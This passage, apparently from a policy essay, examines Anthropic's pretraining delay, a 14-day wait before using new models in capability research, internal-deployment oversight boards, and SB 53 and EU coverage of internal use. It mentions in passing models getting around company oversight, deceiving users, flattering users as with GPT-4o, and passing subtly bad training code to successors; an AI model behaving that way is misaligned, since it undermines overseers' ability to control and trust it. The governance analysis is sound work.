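| What Anthropic held back | How long | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security for the weights and better alignment |
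| General release of new frontier models | No stated length | Improving the filters that detect misuse |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | No stated length | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls |

Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the pretraining delay. Anthropic may extend the delay if progress on safety and security by January is unsatisfactory. Anthropic has not published its standard for starting the run, and OpenAI has not published one for its largest run.

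Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay slows Anthropic's work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would use the time and computers for later stages of their training. That is possible, and a delay to pretraining would look the same to outsiders either way.

Staffing is better evidence that the change is real. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic, including METR, could settle the question by checking how the computers set aside for the next model were used in December.

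### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this a first small step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance (Lotz, 2026, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

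Delaying internal use gives testers time to find a fault before the model can pass it on. For instance, if a model writes subtly bad training code, its successors may inherit the problem, and by then the cause could be hard to trace.

Two weeks isn't long for that. Amodei himself proposed that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Nolan. If major models arrive about every 110 days, a 14-day wait takes up an eighth of the gap between them, while 60 days would take up more than half. The mathematician Olle Häggström scathingly criticized the two-week wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He considered a case in which six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks, and the actual slowdown would be smaller because researchers could continue working with the previous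 model.

How the wait ends matters at least as much as how long it lasts. As Anthropic describes it, the rule expires after a fixed time, whether or not the model has passed any test. If a test on day 12 found something alarming, the rule alone would not stop researchers from using the model on day 15. Anthropic could fix this by making 14 days the minimum and requiring a named person outside the research teams to approve the model's first use. The rule also lets staff use the model for other work from the first day, so the company needs a separate gate for internal deployment.

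### A team and a board for internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an Apollo Research report by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, proposes one way to run such a gate. An internal deployment team would apply the company's rules on who may use a new model and for what, and would monitor that use. An internal deployment oversight board would supervise the team.

The proposal fills a gap. Users complain and journalists notice when a public launch goes badly, as they did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but outsiders may learn that an internal deployment has gone badly only if the model attacks one of them or the company tells them.

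Internal deployment also weakens the usual separation between the people who want a model and the people who check it. A red team researcher gains little from a product launch, but may be eager to use a powerful new model to write attacks. Most of the company's technical staff will also want to use it. The oversight board should therefore include somebody who doesn't use the models for research, preferably from outside the company. If the research chief appoints the team and can overrule the board, the arrangement adds little independence.

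A small company wouldn't need two new bodies. At the browser-agent company, the red team lead could approve access for small groups, and the executive who can lift a hold could approve use by the whole staff. The first 20 users might get an agent that can't send messages or access source code. Wider access could follow if no problems appear in the logs after two weeks.

### What laws and company policies cover before release

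California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. But the developer still decides when internal use is safe enough, and a false police tip would fall far below the law's threshold for catastrophe.

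The European Union's rules are less clear. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. However, it requires developers of the most capable models to address systemic risks from development, and the Code of Practice calls for signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life. A model that a company trains and uses only internally may be partly or wholly outside these rules.

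Company policies go further in places. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework does not depend on the legal computing-power thresholds used in its Frontier Governance Framework. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic no longer promises to pause training, so it appears to have made the November delay by choice and could also choose to end it.

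Amodei thinks voluntary measures can spread, partly because recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic both restricted internet access in October, but each had its own incidents to respond to, so this is weak evidence that one copied the other. Amodei also wants legislation to require risk assessments for internal training runs. According to CyberScoop, he suggests that a federal AI centre could gain the power to decide when a training pause is warranted.

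Some critics doubt that national measures would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland thinks a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement, because the US lead over China is much shorter. Even if Lifland is right, a company acting alone can still achieve the smaller aim of preventing particular accidents with its own gates.

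### Whether early gates slow safety research

Safety researchers need access to dangerous models too. If a gate keeps them from running a model, they can't measure whether it will deceive its users, and they can't build a monitor to catch the deception. A strict gate can even block the tests that would show the model is ready to pass.

OpenAI addressed the first problem by giving safety and alignment work priority on its newly secured systems. It addressed the second by continuing smaller training runs and evaluations while its largest run was on hold.

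The order in which projects move can make a large difference to how long safety research waits. Suppose a company has 40 research projects to move, eight of them on safety, and can move four a week. In random order, each project waits 5.5 weeks on average. If the safety projects go first, their average wait falls by four weeks to 1.5, while the average for the other 32 rises by one week to 6.5.

Safety tests that go first still need protections, because they can be among a lab's most dangerous work. To find out whether a model can hack, a red team may remove its safeguards, give it tools and tell it to attack. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, so exempting tests from the new controls would have left the original problem in place. OpenAI moved its safety work into the stricter environments sooner rather than exempting it.

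Giving safety work priority also gives people a reason to relabel their projects as safety work. Training a model to find software flaws might help defenders, but it might equally make the model better at hacking. Somebody outside the research teams should decide which projects go first, considering what the company would learn from each about whether the paused run can safely restart.
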